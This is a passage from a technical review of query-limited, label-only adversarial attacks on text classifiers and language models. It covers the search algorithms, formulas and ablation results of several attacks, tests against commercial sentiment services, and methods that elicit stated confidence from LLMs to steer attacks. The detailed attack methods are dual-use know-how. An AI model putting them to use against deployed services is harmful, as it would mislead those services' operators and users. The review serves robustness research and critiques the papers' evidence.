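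The attack keeps a table with a weight for each word and each of its synonyms, all starting at zero. At each step it replaces up to five changed words with their originals or other synonyms, then queries the classifier with the resulting text. If the label is still wrong, the new word's weight rises by 0.5 and the old word's falls by 1. If the correct label returns, the new word's weight falls by 0.5 and the old word's rises by 1. A position's weight is the sum of the weights of its original word and all that word's synonyms, so it falls by 0.5 when a replacement there leaves the label wrong and rises by 0.5 when the correct label returns.

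In the toy review, suppose TextHacker has reached "a startlingly honest and comical film". Restoring "funny" makes the review "positive" again, so the attack rejects the change and raises that position's weight to 0.5. The position of "refreshingly" still has a weight of 0. The attack chooses position $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1 - \sigma(W_i)}{\sum_j \left(1 - \sigma(W_j)\right)}$$

where $W_i$ is the position's weight and $\sigma(W) = 1/(1+e^{-W})$. It therefore chooses the position of "refreshingly" 57% of the time and that of "funny" 43% of the time. As evidence accumulates, it increasingly leaves the important replacements alone and tries to undo the others.

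The weights mainly reduce the number of words changed. With 2,000 queries against BERT on IMDB, TextHacker succeeded on 81.5% of reviews and changed 3.4% of the words. Without the weights, it succeeded on 79.6% and changed 6.2%. TextHacker is faster because it doesn't use a sentence encoder while searching. It also changed fewer words than HLBB and TextHoaxer, but its similarity score was lower than theirs.

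LimeAttack starts from the original text and masks several words at once, which changes the label more often than deleting one would. It submits as many randomly masked versions as the text has words, and then fits a linear model to the labels:

$$g(x') = \theta_0 + \sum_i \theta_i\, I_i(x')$$

Here $I_i(x')$ is 1 if word $i$ is still in the text and 0 if not, and $\theta_i$ is the word's estimated importance. The method comes from LIME, a technique for explaining the predictions of black-box models.

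In the toy review, masking any two of the three weighted words leaves one. The label stays "positive" if that word is "refreshingly" but becomes "negative" if it is "honest" or "funny". With "positive" as 1 and "negative" as 0, a linear model that fits these three labels and the original label gives "refreshingly" an importance of 1 and the others 0. The labels are enough to identify the most important word, but not to show that "funny" matters more than "honest".

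LIME is meant to give more weight to masked texts that are closer to the original. In *LimeAttack*, the weight is $\exp(-d^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma = 25$ and $d$ is at most 1. As printed, this formula gives every masked text a weight between 0.998 and 1, so the weighting has almost no effect.

After ranking the words, LimeAttack replaces them in order and keeps up to ten altered texts at each step. Without scores, it can't measure which texts are closest to a wrong label, so it keeps a third with the highest similarity to the original, a third with the lowest, and a third chosen at random. Against BERT on MR, this mixture succeeded on 39.3% of texts, compared with 35.8% when the attack kept only the most similar texts and 32.1% when it chose all of them at random.

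The ranking also helped. When LimeAttack chose words at random instead, its success rate fell from 39.3% to 30.1% on MR and from 36.5% to 32.1% on SST-2, another collection of film-review sentences. These tests allowed 1,000 queries. With a limit of 100, ranking the words would use a fifth of the queries for an average MR snippet and would take more than twice the limit for an IMDB review of average length.

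VIWHard, a 2025 attack, ranks words without querying the victim by training its ranking model on a surrogate. The ranking's usefulness depends on the surrogate and the victim relying on similar words. According to *PivotAttack*, VIWHard then uses a language model to suggest replacements and a genetic algorithm to combine them. *OASIS* (2026) optimises sequences of attackers rather than a single attack.

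### PivotAttack: words that hold the label in place

PivotAttack also starts from the original text, but it evaluates groups of words. It looks for a pivot set, a small group of words whose presence usually preserves the label however the rest of the text changes.

The measure for a set of words $S$ is its retention precision,

$$p_S = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(z \mid S)}\left[\mathbb{1}\left(f(x) = f(z)\right)\right]$$

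where $z$ is a randomly masked version of the text that keeps every word in $S$. In other words, $p_S$ is the probability that the label survives the masking. A pivot set should have a retention precision of at least 0.85, and the attack prefers the smallest set that qualifies.

Suppose the toy review loses each of its other weighted words with probability one half:

| Words kept | Retention precision |
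|---|---|
| none | 0.625 |
| honest | 0.75 |
| funny | 0.75 |
| refreshingly | 1 |

"Refreshingly" is enough on its own, so it forms the pivot set.

The attack can't calculate these probabilities without the weights, so it estimates them from queries. It treats the choice of set as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines and wants to find the best with as few plays as possible. Each candidate set is a machine. A play consists of masking other words at random and querying the result, and it pays 1 if the label stays the same. The search goes as follows:

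1. Submit a few randomly masked versions of the text. If the label hardly ever changes, give up on the text.
2. Make a candidate set from each single word and estimate its retention precision.
3. Calculate an upper and a lower confidence bound for each estimate. Use further queries on the weakest candidate above the 0.85 threshold and the strongest one below it, since these are the hardest to separate.
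4. If the best set still falls short of the threshold, add each of the other words to it in turn and repeat.
5. Replace the words in the pivot set with near-synonyms, choosing the altered text most similar to the original. If queries remain, continue with the other words in order of their estimates.

For the MR snippet "shaping one great character interaction throughline", "great" had the highest retention precision of any single word but did not reach the threshold. Together, "great" and "character" reached it, so they became the pivot set.

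The bandit search can use up to 80 of the 100 queries in the main experiments. The average Yelp review in those experiments has 133 words, so the search can't use a separate query for each word. When it reaches its query limit, it has to use the best set found so far.

The statistical guarantee is also very weak. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen set's retention precision is within $\epsilon$ of the best candidate's. *PivotAttack* sets $\delta$ to 0.85 and $\epsilon$ to 0.9, so the guarantee allows an error of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and holds with a probability of at least only 15%. These settings also make the first step rely on very few samples. If five masked texts all keep the label, the lower bound on retention precision is already 0.97, compared with 0.55 for a more usual $\delta$ of 0.05. The search may still work as a rule of thumb, but the theory provides little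 support for it.

The words sufficient to keep a label may also not be the ones an attacker needs to change. In the toy review, keeping "refreshingly" guarantees a "positive" label, but replacing it with "startlingly" leaves the review "positive" because "honest" and "funny" still outweigh the bias. If a long review praises a film in ten places, each enough to preserve the label, changing one of them will not change the label.

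The ablations, which remove parts of the attack one at a time, suggest that the pivot set helps moderately. These are the success rates against a recurrent network with 100 queries:

| Version | Yelp | MR |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 16.8% | 50.6% |
| Random pivot set | 13.7% | 46.0% |
| Fixed limit on words changed | 14.4% | 47.2% |
| Other words in random order | 16.6% | 50.2% |

Choosing the pivot set at random lowers the attack's success rate but still leaves more than four fifths of it. Replacing the attack's flexible limit on changed words with a fixed limit of 10% lowers the success rate almost as much.

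A second ablation used 300 queries. Removing the bandit search lowered success from 15.2% to 13.6% on Yelp and from 49.8% to 46.3% on MR. Two results are odd. The full attack did slightly worse than with 100 queries, although *PivotAttack* reports elsewhere that its success rises with the budget. Removing the first step, which gives up on unpromising texts, also lowered success. But each text has its own budget, so abandoning one shouldn't leave more queries for another.

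### LBA: sampling guided by past label changes

LBA, the attack by Guo and colleagues, starts from a randomly altered text and can return to any position changed at the start. This is meant to avoid a weakness of greedy searches such as HQA-Attack, which stops considering a position for replacement once it has restored the original word there, even if a better text would change that word and restore others.

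It borrows from Metropolis–Hastings sampling, a method for exploring a large set of possibilities by moving from one to another at random. The method favours moves to better options but sometimes accepts worse ones, which helps it escape dead ends. LBA works like this:

1. Pick one of the allowed positions at random and replace its word with a random synonym.
2. Calculate an acceptance rate for the new text without querying the classifier.
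3. Compare the rate with a random number. If the rate is lower, discard the new text and go back to step 1.
4. Otherwise, move to the new text and query it. If its label is wrong, record which position changed and restore as many original words as possible.

The acceptance rate for a move from the current text $x_t$ to a candidate $x'$ is

$$\alpha(x', x_t) = \min\left(1, \frac{\pi(x')\, g(x_t \mid x')}{\pi(x_t)\, g(x' \mid x_t)}\right)$$

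where $\pi(x') = A(x')\,Q(x', x)$ scores how promising a text is. The quality $Q$ is a weighted sum of four measures: the reduction in words changed since the start (0.50), similarity to the original (0.25), grammar (0.15) and fluency (0.10).

The other factor, $A$, uses past labels as evidence. If $c_j$ is the number of times position $j$ has been among those that produced a wrong label, then a text made by changing position $j$ gets

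$$A(x') = \frac{e^{c_j}}{\sum_t e^{c_t}}$$

Because of the exponential, small differences in the counts have a large effect on the acceptance rate. Suppose the current text came from a position with a count of 3 and the candidate from one with a count of 2. If the candidate's quality is 10% higher and the $g$ terms cancel out, the acceptance rate is $1.1 \times e^{-1}$, or 0.40. If the counts were swapped, it would be 1. A difference of three in the counts changes the ratio by a factor of 20, which would outweigh most differences in quality.

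The $g$ terms are supposed to guide the search towards texts similar to the original. But as printed, their ratio is $e^{\mathrm{Sim}(x_t, x) - \mathrm{Sim}(x', x)}$, which slightly lowers the acceptance rate of a candidate that is more similar to the original than the current text is. For example, raising the similarity from 0.82 to 0.84 multiplies the rate by 0.98.

In standard Metropolis–Hastings, $g$ is the probability of proposing each move, but LBA proposes words at random and calculates $g$ separately. Its scoring rule also changes as the counts grow. These differences cast doubt on Guo and colleagues' claim that the standard convergence guarantee applies. Even if it does, a guarantee about the long run is of little use with 50 queries. In practice, the formula serves as a filter that selects which texts to query and uses no queries itself.

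The ablation, against BERT on MR, tested each half of the score on its own:

| Score used | Words changed | Similarity | Accepted texts with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 16.6% | 0.83 | 21.8% |
| Past label changes only | 19.6% | 0.83 | 30.6% |
| Both | 14.0% | 0.85 | 28.8% |

Past labels make successful queries more likely, and the quality score keeps the changes small. Guo and colleagues say this test used 100 queries, but the full attack's results are identical to those they report elsewhere for 50 queries.

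They also compared attacks at several budgets. These are the shares of words changed against BERT:

| Attack | MR, 50 queries | MR, 100 | MR, 150 | IMDB, 400 | IMDB, 700 | IMDB, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextHoaxer | 21.6% | 16.9% | 15.8% | 14.1% | 10.0% | 8.8% |
| LeapAttack | 23.6% | 17.0% | 14.7% | 19.9% | 10.9% | 9.3% |
| HQA-Attack | 25.2% | 16.2% | 14.4% | 17.9% | 14.0% | 10.1% |
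| LBA | 14.0% | 12.4% | 12.1% | 4.2% | 3.9% | 3.7% |

On MR, LBA's advantage is largest with 50 queries and shrinks quickly as the other attacks get more queries to restore original words. With so few queries, HQA-Attack does worse than the older TextHoaxer, perhaps because it is still reversing the random changes it started with.

The IMDB figures are harder to interpret. With 1,000 queries against BERT, HQA-Attack changed 10.1% of the words in the experiments by Guo and colleagues but 3.6% in those by Liu and colleagues, and the lower figure is about the same as LBA's result. The two teams attacked differently trained copies of BERT and sampled different texts. Guo and colleagues also count the queries used to find a starting text, which may not have been counted in some earlier results. LBA's large lead on IMDB therefore depends on how well the other attacks performed in this test.

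### Tests on commercial services

Liu and colleagues tested three attacks on the sentiment services of Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud. Because of the services' limits, they used only 100 MR reviews of at least 20 words and allowed each attack 350 queries per review. Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is according to a language model, so lower is better.

| Service | Attack | Similarity | Words changed | Perplexity |
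|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | TextHoaxer | 0.76 | 7.18% | 253 |
| Google Cloud | LeapAttack | 0.73 | 10.70% | 295 |
| Google Cloud | HQA-Attack | 0.82 | 7.12% | 244 |
| Alibaba Cloud | TextHoaxer | 0.78 | 6.19% | 261 |
| Alibaba Cloud | LeapAttack | 0.78 | 7.20% | 285 |
| Alibaba Cloud | HQA-Attack | 0.83 | 6.18% | 255 |

HQA-Attack found texts more similar to the originals than TextHoaxer did, but changed almost the same share of words, with a difference of 0.007 percentage points on Alibaba's service. The results don't include success rates, which would measure how often each attack fooled the services.

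Yu and colleagues tested attacks on Amazon's sentiment service, allowing 2,000 queries for each of 20 IMDB reviews. TextHacker succeeded on 75% of the reviews, and HLBB and TextHoaxer on 65% each, a difference of only two reviews. TextHacker also changed fewer words, 3.1% compared with more than 5% for the others, and took about six minutes per review instead of nine.

*LimeAttack* tested commercial language models on 100 MR texts, with 100 queries per text. The attack succeeded on 61% of texts against GPT-3 and 25% against ChatGPT, both now old models. Together, these tests show that label-only attacks can work on real services within a few hundred or a few thousand queries, but the tests are too small to rank the attacks reliably.

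### Which starting point uses fewer queries?

*LimeAttack* and *PivotAttack* both argue that starting from the original text is more efficient than starting from a random change to it, because the attacker doesn't have to undo unnecessary changes. The disadvantage is that the attacker has no adversarial example until the label changes, whereas after a successful random start it already has one and can stop at any time.

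The scoring rules affect which approach looks better. *LimeAttack* counts an attack as successful only if it changes less than 10% of the words, which allows one change in a 20-word snippet. An attack that starts by randomly replacing eight of those words must then undo seven. A search from the original text could find the one remaining replacement directly, if it picked the right word to replace.

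LimeAttack's advantage was small. With 100 queries against BERT on MR, it succeeded on 29.2% of texts, while the attacks with a random start succeeded on 26.5% to 27.0%. PivotAttack had the highest success rate in most of its own tests with 100 queries. However, its successful attacks on Yelp texts changed only one or two words on average, so the Yelp tests provide little evidence about whether it is good at finding combinations of words, its claimed strength.

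Random starts look better in papers that allow more changes and compare the quality of the altered texts. LBA fooled BERT on most MR texts with 50 queries, but it changed 14% of the words on average, which means many of its successes would exceed LimeAttack's 10% limit.

A direct comparison of the newest methods would help settle the question, but PivotAttack's experiments don't include HQA-Attack or LBA, and LBA's don't include LimeAttack or PivotAttack. For now, starting from the original text seems better when the attacker can change only one or two words. When more changes are acceptable, LBA's results suggest that a random start can also work with few queries if the attacker chooses the later queries carefully.

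## Substitutes for the missing confidence scores

A label-only attacker can also use a substitute for the hidden scores. If the victim is a language model, the attacker can prompt it to include a confidence estimate in its reply. If its answers to the same input vary, the attacker can count how often each label comes up. If neither works, the attacker can train a surrogate model to imitate the victim and use the surrogate's scores.

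### Asking for a confidence

Formento and colleagues call their attack CEAttack, after "confidence elicitation". It uses a language model as the classifier and evaluates each text in four steps:

1. Ask the model for its $k$ best guesses at the label. $k$ is 20 for film reviews and news items, and 6 for yes-or-no questions.
2. Send the text again with the guesses, and ask for a confidence in each one: "Highest", "High", "Medium", "Low" or "Lowest".
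3. Keep a total, $\alpha$, for each label. A guess adds 1 to its label's total, and its confidence adds between 5 (for "Highest") and 1 (for "Lowest").
4. Divide each label's total by the sum of all the totals:

$$\mu_c = \frac{\alpha_c}{\sum_j \alpha_j}$$

The result is the mean of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. The label with the highest mean counts as the model's prediction.

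Suppose a language model classifies the toy review, and the attacker asks for only four guesses. Formento and colleagues also include a constant of 1, which this example treats as each label's starting value.

| Text | Guesses and stated confidences | Total for "positive" | Total for "negative" | Mean for "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| original | positive (High), positive (High), positive (Medium), negative (Low) | 15 | 4 | 0.79 |
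| "refreshingly" → "startlingly" | positive (Medium), positive (Medium), positive (Low), negative (Medium) | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |

The label is "positive" both times, but the mean has fallen, so the attacker can tell that "startlingly" helped.

The mean depends more on how the guesses divide between the labels than on the confidences. If all 20 guesses are "positive", lowering every confidence from "Highest" to "Lowest" reduces the mean only from 0.99 to 0.98. The model also writes the guesses one after another in a single reply, so they are not independent samples.

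CEAttack searches forwards from the original text, as TextFooler does. It picks up to five words at random and tries synonyms for each. If a synonym lowers the mean for the correct label, the attack keeps it and goes on to the next word. It stops when another label has the highest mean.

One SST-2 review says that "the film is a refreshingly serious look at young women". Formento and colleagues let the search continue after the label changed, to see what would happen to the mean:

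| Latest replacement | Label | Mean for "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| none | positive | 0.13 |
| refreshingly → blithely | positive | 0.33 |
| look → heed | negative | 0.78 |
| fanciful → awesome | negative | 0.94 |
| humor → fun | negative | 0.97 |
| serious → deeply | negative | 0.97 |

The attack would normally have stopped at "a blithely serious heed". A label-only attacker would have missed the effect of "blithely". The later scores also show how far the text has moved past the decision boundary.

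### Does the stated confidence help?

The main baseline was SSPAttack, a label-only attack from 2023. Like HLBB, it begins with a random start and works back towards the original text. These are the success rates for SSPAttack, TextHoaxer and CEAttack:

| Model | Collection | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | CEAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | SST-2 | 8.4% | 9.7% | 19.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | AG's News | 19.4% | 26.7% | 30.7% |
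| Llama-3-8B | StrategyQA | 24.7% | 29.7% | 45.7% |
| Mistral-7B | SST-2 | 16.1% | 14.1% | 17.9% |
| Mistral-7B | AG's News | 26.4% | 20.0% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B | StrategyQA | 26.2% | 31.0% | 39.3% |

CEAttack had the highest success rate every time, though its lead against Mistral on SST-2 was small. The StrategyQA results call for some caution because Llama got only 60% of the questions right before any attack. These are yes-or-no questions that take several facts to answer, and many of Llama's correct answers were probably close to guesses, which a small change in wording can reverse. In one example, replacing "related" with "connected" changed the answer to "Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than Julius Caesar?"

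In attacks on Llama with SST-2, CEAttack fooled the model on twice as many reviews as SSPAttack, with almost the same number of queries per success. Dividing all the queries, including those from failed attacks, by the number of successes gives about 111 for CEAttack and 114 for SSPAttack. Counting only successful attacks makes CEAttack look much more efficient, with an average of 25.6 queries against 83.0 for SSPAttack. Over all attacks, however, CEAttack averaged 21.8 queries and SSPAttack only 11.1. These averages imply that SSPAttack's failed attacks stopped after about three queries, probably because the random start hadn't changed the label.

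The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the stated confidence, because CEAttack also searches in the opposite direction from SSPAttack. A better test would run the same forward search without the confidence, and an experiment on about 100 SST-2 reviews comes close to this. CEAttack succeeded on 11.8% of the reviews when it could replace only one word, compared with 20.0% when it could replace five. An attack limited to one replacement can't build on a partial fall in confidence, so it succeeds only if that replacement changes the label. A simple forward search that used only labels may therefore have been able to find more than half of the five-replacement successes.

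Another experiment gives clearer evidence that the stated confidence is informative. The attack ranked words by deletion, as TextFooler does, instead of choosing them at random, and used the mean as the score. This raised its success rate against Llama from 19.7% to 28.3% on SST-2 and from 30.7% to 34.1% on AG's News. It made no real difference on StrategyQA, where the stated confidences were least informative. The ranking also took extra queries, and successful attacks on SST-2 now averaged 35.7 queries.

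### Is this still label-only access?

CEAttack uses none of the model's internal scores, but it receives 20 guesses and 20 confidences for each film review, far more than a single label. In their conference slides, Formento and colleagues assume a fixed model with prompts that elicit confidence, a working method for combining the replies, and full access to the input text. These assumptions fit someone typing into a chat window or a product that displays its confidence, but not the earlier example of a shop that fixes its own prompt.

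An attacker who knew which model the shop used could run the two prompts on it from a separate account, but that account's model would then be a surrogate, and the altered review might not fool the shop. In the experiments by Formento and colleagues, even the label comes from the combined guesses and confidences, so a text that succeeds there might not change the model's answer when it is simply asked for one label.

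The main tests used two open models, and an appendix adds GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI. At the time, OpenAI returned token probabilities for some of its chat models. On GPT-4o, CEAttack succeeded on 14.6% of SST-2 reviews and 9.2% of news items, compared with 5.3% and 1.1% for SSPAttack. A stronger version, which ranked words by deletion and tried up to 50 synonyms for each, succeeded on 28.4% of SST-2 reviews, with 108 queries per successful attack. The method worked less often on GPT-4o than on Llama with the same number of synonyms.

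The paper also doesn't make clear what counts as a query. Each evaluation takes two prompts, but elsewhere the paper describes elicitation as requiring "only a single call". One experiment suggests that each pair of prompts counts as one query. With at most five words to replace and one synonym for each, the attack used an average of 5.7 queries per news item, which is close to one for the original and one for each of five altered texts. If a query is two prompts, a successful SST-2 attack on Llama needed about 51 prompts, not 25.6. In practice, SSPAttack would need only one prompt per label, so CEAttack would still use fewer prompts on successful texts, but about twice as many per success once failures are included.

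### How reliable is a stated confidence?

Formento and colleagues argue that the confidences are accurate enough to guide an attack because they are well calibrated. A model is calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it states a confidence of 80%. To measure this, they sorted 500 predictions into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

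where $B_m$ is a group of predictions, $n$ is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of the group that was right, and conf is the group's average confidence. An error of 0.10 means that confidence and accuracy differed by ten percentage points on average. The table also gives the AUROC, which measures how well the scores separate examples with different true labels. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

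| Model | SST-2: error; AUROC | AG's News: error; AUROC | StrategyQA: error; AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.126; 0.97 | 0.138; 0.93 | 0.049; 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.154; 0.95 | 0.122; 0.88 | 0.130; 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 0.029; 0.97 | 0.064; 0.93 | 0.230; 0.74 |

An attacker needs the model's stated confidence to fall when a replacement brings a text closer to a wrong label. Calibration error doesn't quite measure this. If a model is right on 60% of questions and its stated confidence is always 60%, its calibration error is zero, but its confidence can't guide a search. Llama is somewhat like this on StrategyQA, where it has its lowest calibration error but also its lowest AUROC. By contrast, stated confidence that is always ten points too high would still guide a search well.

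Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions*, checked this directly for images. They altered a picture of a dog step by step, using the real logits of the open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B. At each step, they also asked the model to rate its confidence, from 1 to 100, that the picture contained a dog. It nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, so most small improvements did not change its answer.

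Formento and colleagues also got weaker results when they asked for one guess and a confidence between 0 and 1 instead of many guesses. CEAttack's success rate against Llama fell from 19.7% to 16.7% on SST-2 and from 45.7% to 25.9% on StrategyQA. Asking for many guesses probably helps because even a few changed guesses can shift the mean. But on SST-2, asking for one guess took less than a third of the time, which makes the small drop in success easier to accept.

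Zhang and colleagues had more success with comparisons. They showed the model the current image and a slightly altered one, and asked whether the second was less likely to contain a dog. On average, the answers agreed with the real logits. The model sometimes chose the wrong image, but only when the two had similar logits. More often, it missed an improvement, which slows the search but doesn't misdirect it. For the toy review, an attacker could ask which of two versions was less positive. This would again require control over the prompt, and Zhang and colleagues' classification tests used only images.

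Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the stated confidence itself. They adapted TextFooler to look for synonyms that lower it, and tested the attack on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5 with three sets of questions. The attack succeeded in about 29% of cases, and in those it lowered the stated confidence by 18.5 percentage points on average.

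The attack's success rate depended heavily on the prompt. With a prompt for only an answer and a confidence score, the attack affected 3.5% to 25% of questions. With a prompt for a confidence score at each step of the reasoning, it affected 43% to 65%. An attacker facing the simpler prompt would therefore often see the same confidence after every replacement and learn little more than from labels alone.

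Lowering a language model's stated confidence also does not necessarily bring its answer closer to changing. A classifier's label changes once the correct label's probability falls below another's, but Obadinma and Zhu point out that no such rule connects a language model's answer to the confidence it states. CEAttack partly avoids this problem by calculating the label and the confidence from the same set of guesses. The problem returns if the attacker has to fool a system that uses a different prompt.

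### Adding instructions and a second kind of edit

*Exploiting Prompt-induced Confidence for Black-Box Attacks on LLMs* (Chen, Tang and Chen, 2025) builds on CEAttack. Its attack, PGEA, adds an instruction to the start of the prompt, such as a request to verify the relevant information carefully before answering. PGEA also uses a language model to fill a masked part of the text with new wording. It combines these edits with synonym replacement and uses the stated confidence to choose between the results.

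Against Llama, PGEA succeeded on 33.9% of SST-2 reviews and 77.0% of StrategyQA questions, compared with 19.7% and 45.7% for CEAttack. Chen and colleagues didn't test the instructions and the new edit separately, so either could explain the difference. The new edit alone could raise the success rate because it allows changes that CEAttack can't make.

The evidence for the instructions is mixed. Chen and colleagues say that the instructions consistently improve calibration, and one reduced Llama's error on SST-2 from 0.126 to 0.073. But the same instruction increased Mistral's error on SST-2 from 0.154 to 0.167 and lowered its AUROC on StrategyQA from 0.64 to 0.54, close to random. PGEA's success rate also varied widely between models. On StrategyQA, it was 77.0% against Llama but only 12.4% against Gemma2-9B, another open model.

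Chen and colleagues also say that PGEA uses fewer queries, but they give no query counts. Their results for the older attacks are identical to those of Formento and colleagues, which suggests that they copied those results instead of rerunning the attacks.

### Counting repeated answers

A language model usually chooses each word at random according to its probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is by dividing the logits before the softmax. At temperature 1, a model that gives "positive" a probability of 0.83 will answer "positive" about 83 times in 100. An attacker who sends the same text many times can therefore estimate the probability from the labels alone.

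This doesn't work near a temperature of zero, where the model almost always gives its most likely answer. It also doesn't work on an ordinary classifier, which always returns the same label for the same text.

Even when the answers do vary, small differences take many queries to detect. Suppose a replacement lowers the probability of the correct label from $p_1$ to $p_2$, and the attacker samples each text $n$ times. The standard error of the estimated difference, its typical random error, is

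$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

By the usual statistical standard, the difference should be at least 1.96 standard errors. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.85, this requires

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \, (0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.85 \times 0.15)}{0.05^2} \approx 334$$

or roughly 330 samples of each text. Even then, the estimated difference would reach the standard only about half the time, because random error can make it smaller than the real one. Reaching it 80% of the time would take about 680 samples.

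The toy review shows how quickly the cost rises as the effect of a replacement gets smaller:

| Replacement | Probability of "positive" | Samples of each text |
|---|---|---|
| refreshingly → startlingly | 0.83 → 0.57 | about 22 |
| funny → comical | 0.83 → 0.69 | about 70 |
| honest → frank | 0.83 → 0.80 | about 1,300 |

A search that tried ten synonyms for each of five words would have to measure 50 altered texts and the original. At 334 samples per text, it would need about 17,000 queries. By comparison, TextFooler needed 166 queries for an average MR snippet.

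An attacker doesn't need to be this certain about every replacement and could accept some mistakes to save queries. Formento and colleagues considered 20 samples per text. For a fall from 0.90 to 0.85, the standard error would be about 0.10, twice the fall, so the search could find only the most damaging replacements. They found that sampling gave better calibration than stated confidence for Llama on SST-2 but much worse on StrategyQA, and rejected it as impractical because every altered text would take 20 calls.

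Random answers also make it harder to tell whether an attack has worked. If each altered text has a 5% chance of getting the wrong label on each query, an attacker who tries 50 has a 92% chance of seeing at least one wrong label. A text that got the wrong label would still usually get the correct one if the attacker sent it again.

This may partly explain the results when Formento and colleagues raised the temperature from about zero to 0.7. CEAttack's success rate against Llama on SST-2 rose from 19.7% to 35.8%, while SSPAttack's fell from 9.7% to 5.4%. SSPAttack queries the model again after each change to an adversarial text, so it has less opportunity to benefit from one lucky answer.

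### Training a surrogate on the victim's labels

A surrogate gives the attacker exact scores and gradients, though for a different model. Graham-Cumming used one against a spam filter in 2004. He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, did the same with neural networks:

1. Collect texts on similar subjects to those the victim handles, such as Amazon reviews for a classifier of Yelp reviews.
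2. Submit them to the victim and record its output.
3. Train a public copy of BERT to give the same output.
4. Attack this surrogate with full access to its gradients, and submit the altered texts to the victim.

He et al. mostly trained the surrogate on the victim's full probabilities, but they also tried training it on labels alone. The transfer rates below are the shares of altered texts that the victim misclassified. They estimated the costs using Google's prices.

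| Collection | Queries | Cost | Transfer rate, probabilities | Transfer rate, labels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustpilot reviews | 22,142 | $22 | 48.6% | 40.2% |
| Yelp | 520,000 | $520 | 35.5% | 21.6% |
| AG's News | 112,000 | $112 | 47.5% | 33.0% |
| Blog posts | 7,098 | $7 | 64.9% | 51.4% |

Two models can agree on nearly all ordinary texts and still have different decision boundaries. Giving the surrogate labels instead of probabilities lowered its accuracy on ordinary AG's News texts only slightly, from 90.5% to 90.0%, but cut the transfer rate by almost a third, from 47.5% to 33.0%.

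These transfer rates are for misspelled words, not synonyms. When He and colleagues used TextFooler on surrogates trained with probabilities, only 17% to 35% of the altered texts transferred. They don't report TextFooler's results for surrogates trained on labels alone, which would be the closest match to a label-only word-substitution attack. Training on labels alone reduced transfer for misspellings, so it would probably reduce TextFooler's rates too.

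Maheshwary and colleagues had objected that training surrogates takes a lot of resources. The number of queries per text depends on how many texts the attacker wants to alter. The surrogate for AG's News took 112,000 queries to train, as many as 112 separate attacks of 1,000 queries each. Once it is trained, each altered text needs only one more query, to test it. Fewer training queries can also be enough. With a tenth as many, the surrogate for AG's News still reached 89.1% accuracy, although the one for blog posts reached only 36.8%.

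More evidence supports their other objection, that adversarial texts may not transfer between different kinds of model. He et al. used BERT-base as the surrogate to attack six victim models trained on AG's News. The transfer rate was 47.5% when the victim was also BERT-base, but 27.7% when it was RoBERTa-large, a related model with a different training method. An attacker often can't know which model a closed service uses.

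### Transfer without querying the victim

In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) studied how well attacks transfer between 63 classifiers, with no queries to guide the attack on the victim. They altered texts to fool one classifier, then submitted 500 of the successful ones to the others. The transfer rates below are averages on AG's News for PWWS, the score-based synonym attack described earlier. LSTM is a type of recurrent network, and the BERT family includes RoBERTa and ALBERT.

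| Surrogate | Victim: LSTM | Victim: convolutional network | Victim: BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional network | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Transfer works best between similar models and isn't symmetrical. Texts made for the BERT family fooled LSTMs 35.7% of the time, but texts made for LSTMs fooled the BERT family only 19.0% of the time. Yuan and colleagues suggest that BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few has less effect.

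To find out which differences matter most, they changed one feature of the surrogate at a time. As a baseline, they trained each victim twice from different random starting values and measured transfer between the two copies. Transfer fell most when they changed how the surrogate splits text (into characters, parts of words or whole words). With PWWS on AG's News, this lowered the transfer rate by 29 percentage points from the baseline. Changing the type of network lowered it by 20 points, and changing the number of layers by 7.

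Even these rates were achieved with classifiers that all learned from the same training set, which an attacker can rarely obtain for a commercial service. He et al. avoid the need for that set by training on the victim's own answers, but this requires querying the victim.

HLBB's texts transfer less well than those of PWWS. Maheshwary and colleagues altered IMDB reviews to fool one model and measured how accurately two others classified them:

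| Model used to make the texts | Accuracy of BERT | Accuracy of convolutional network | Accuracy of LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (original reviews) | 90.0% | 89.2% | 89.8% |
| BERT | 1.1% | 85.0% | 86.9% |
| Convolutional network | 84.6% | 0.0% | 79.1% |
| LSTM | 80.8% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The attack almost always fools the model it queries but lowers the accuracy of the other models by only 3 to 16 percentage points. Maheshwary and colleagues say their adversarial texts transfer better than those of earlier attacks, but their transfer results include no other attack.

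HLBB stops near the decision boundary. An attacker with a surrogate's scores could move the text well past that boundary, so that the text might still fool a somewhat different victim, but the extra replacements would make it less similar to the original.

An attacker can also target several surrogates at once. Yuan and colleagues averaged the logits of a small group of models and searched for texts that fooled the group. They chose the group with a genetic algorithm that favoured models whose adversarial texts transferred well to the other models. Texts that fooled the group transferred better than those made with one model.

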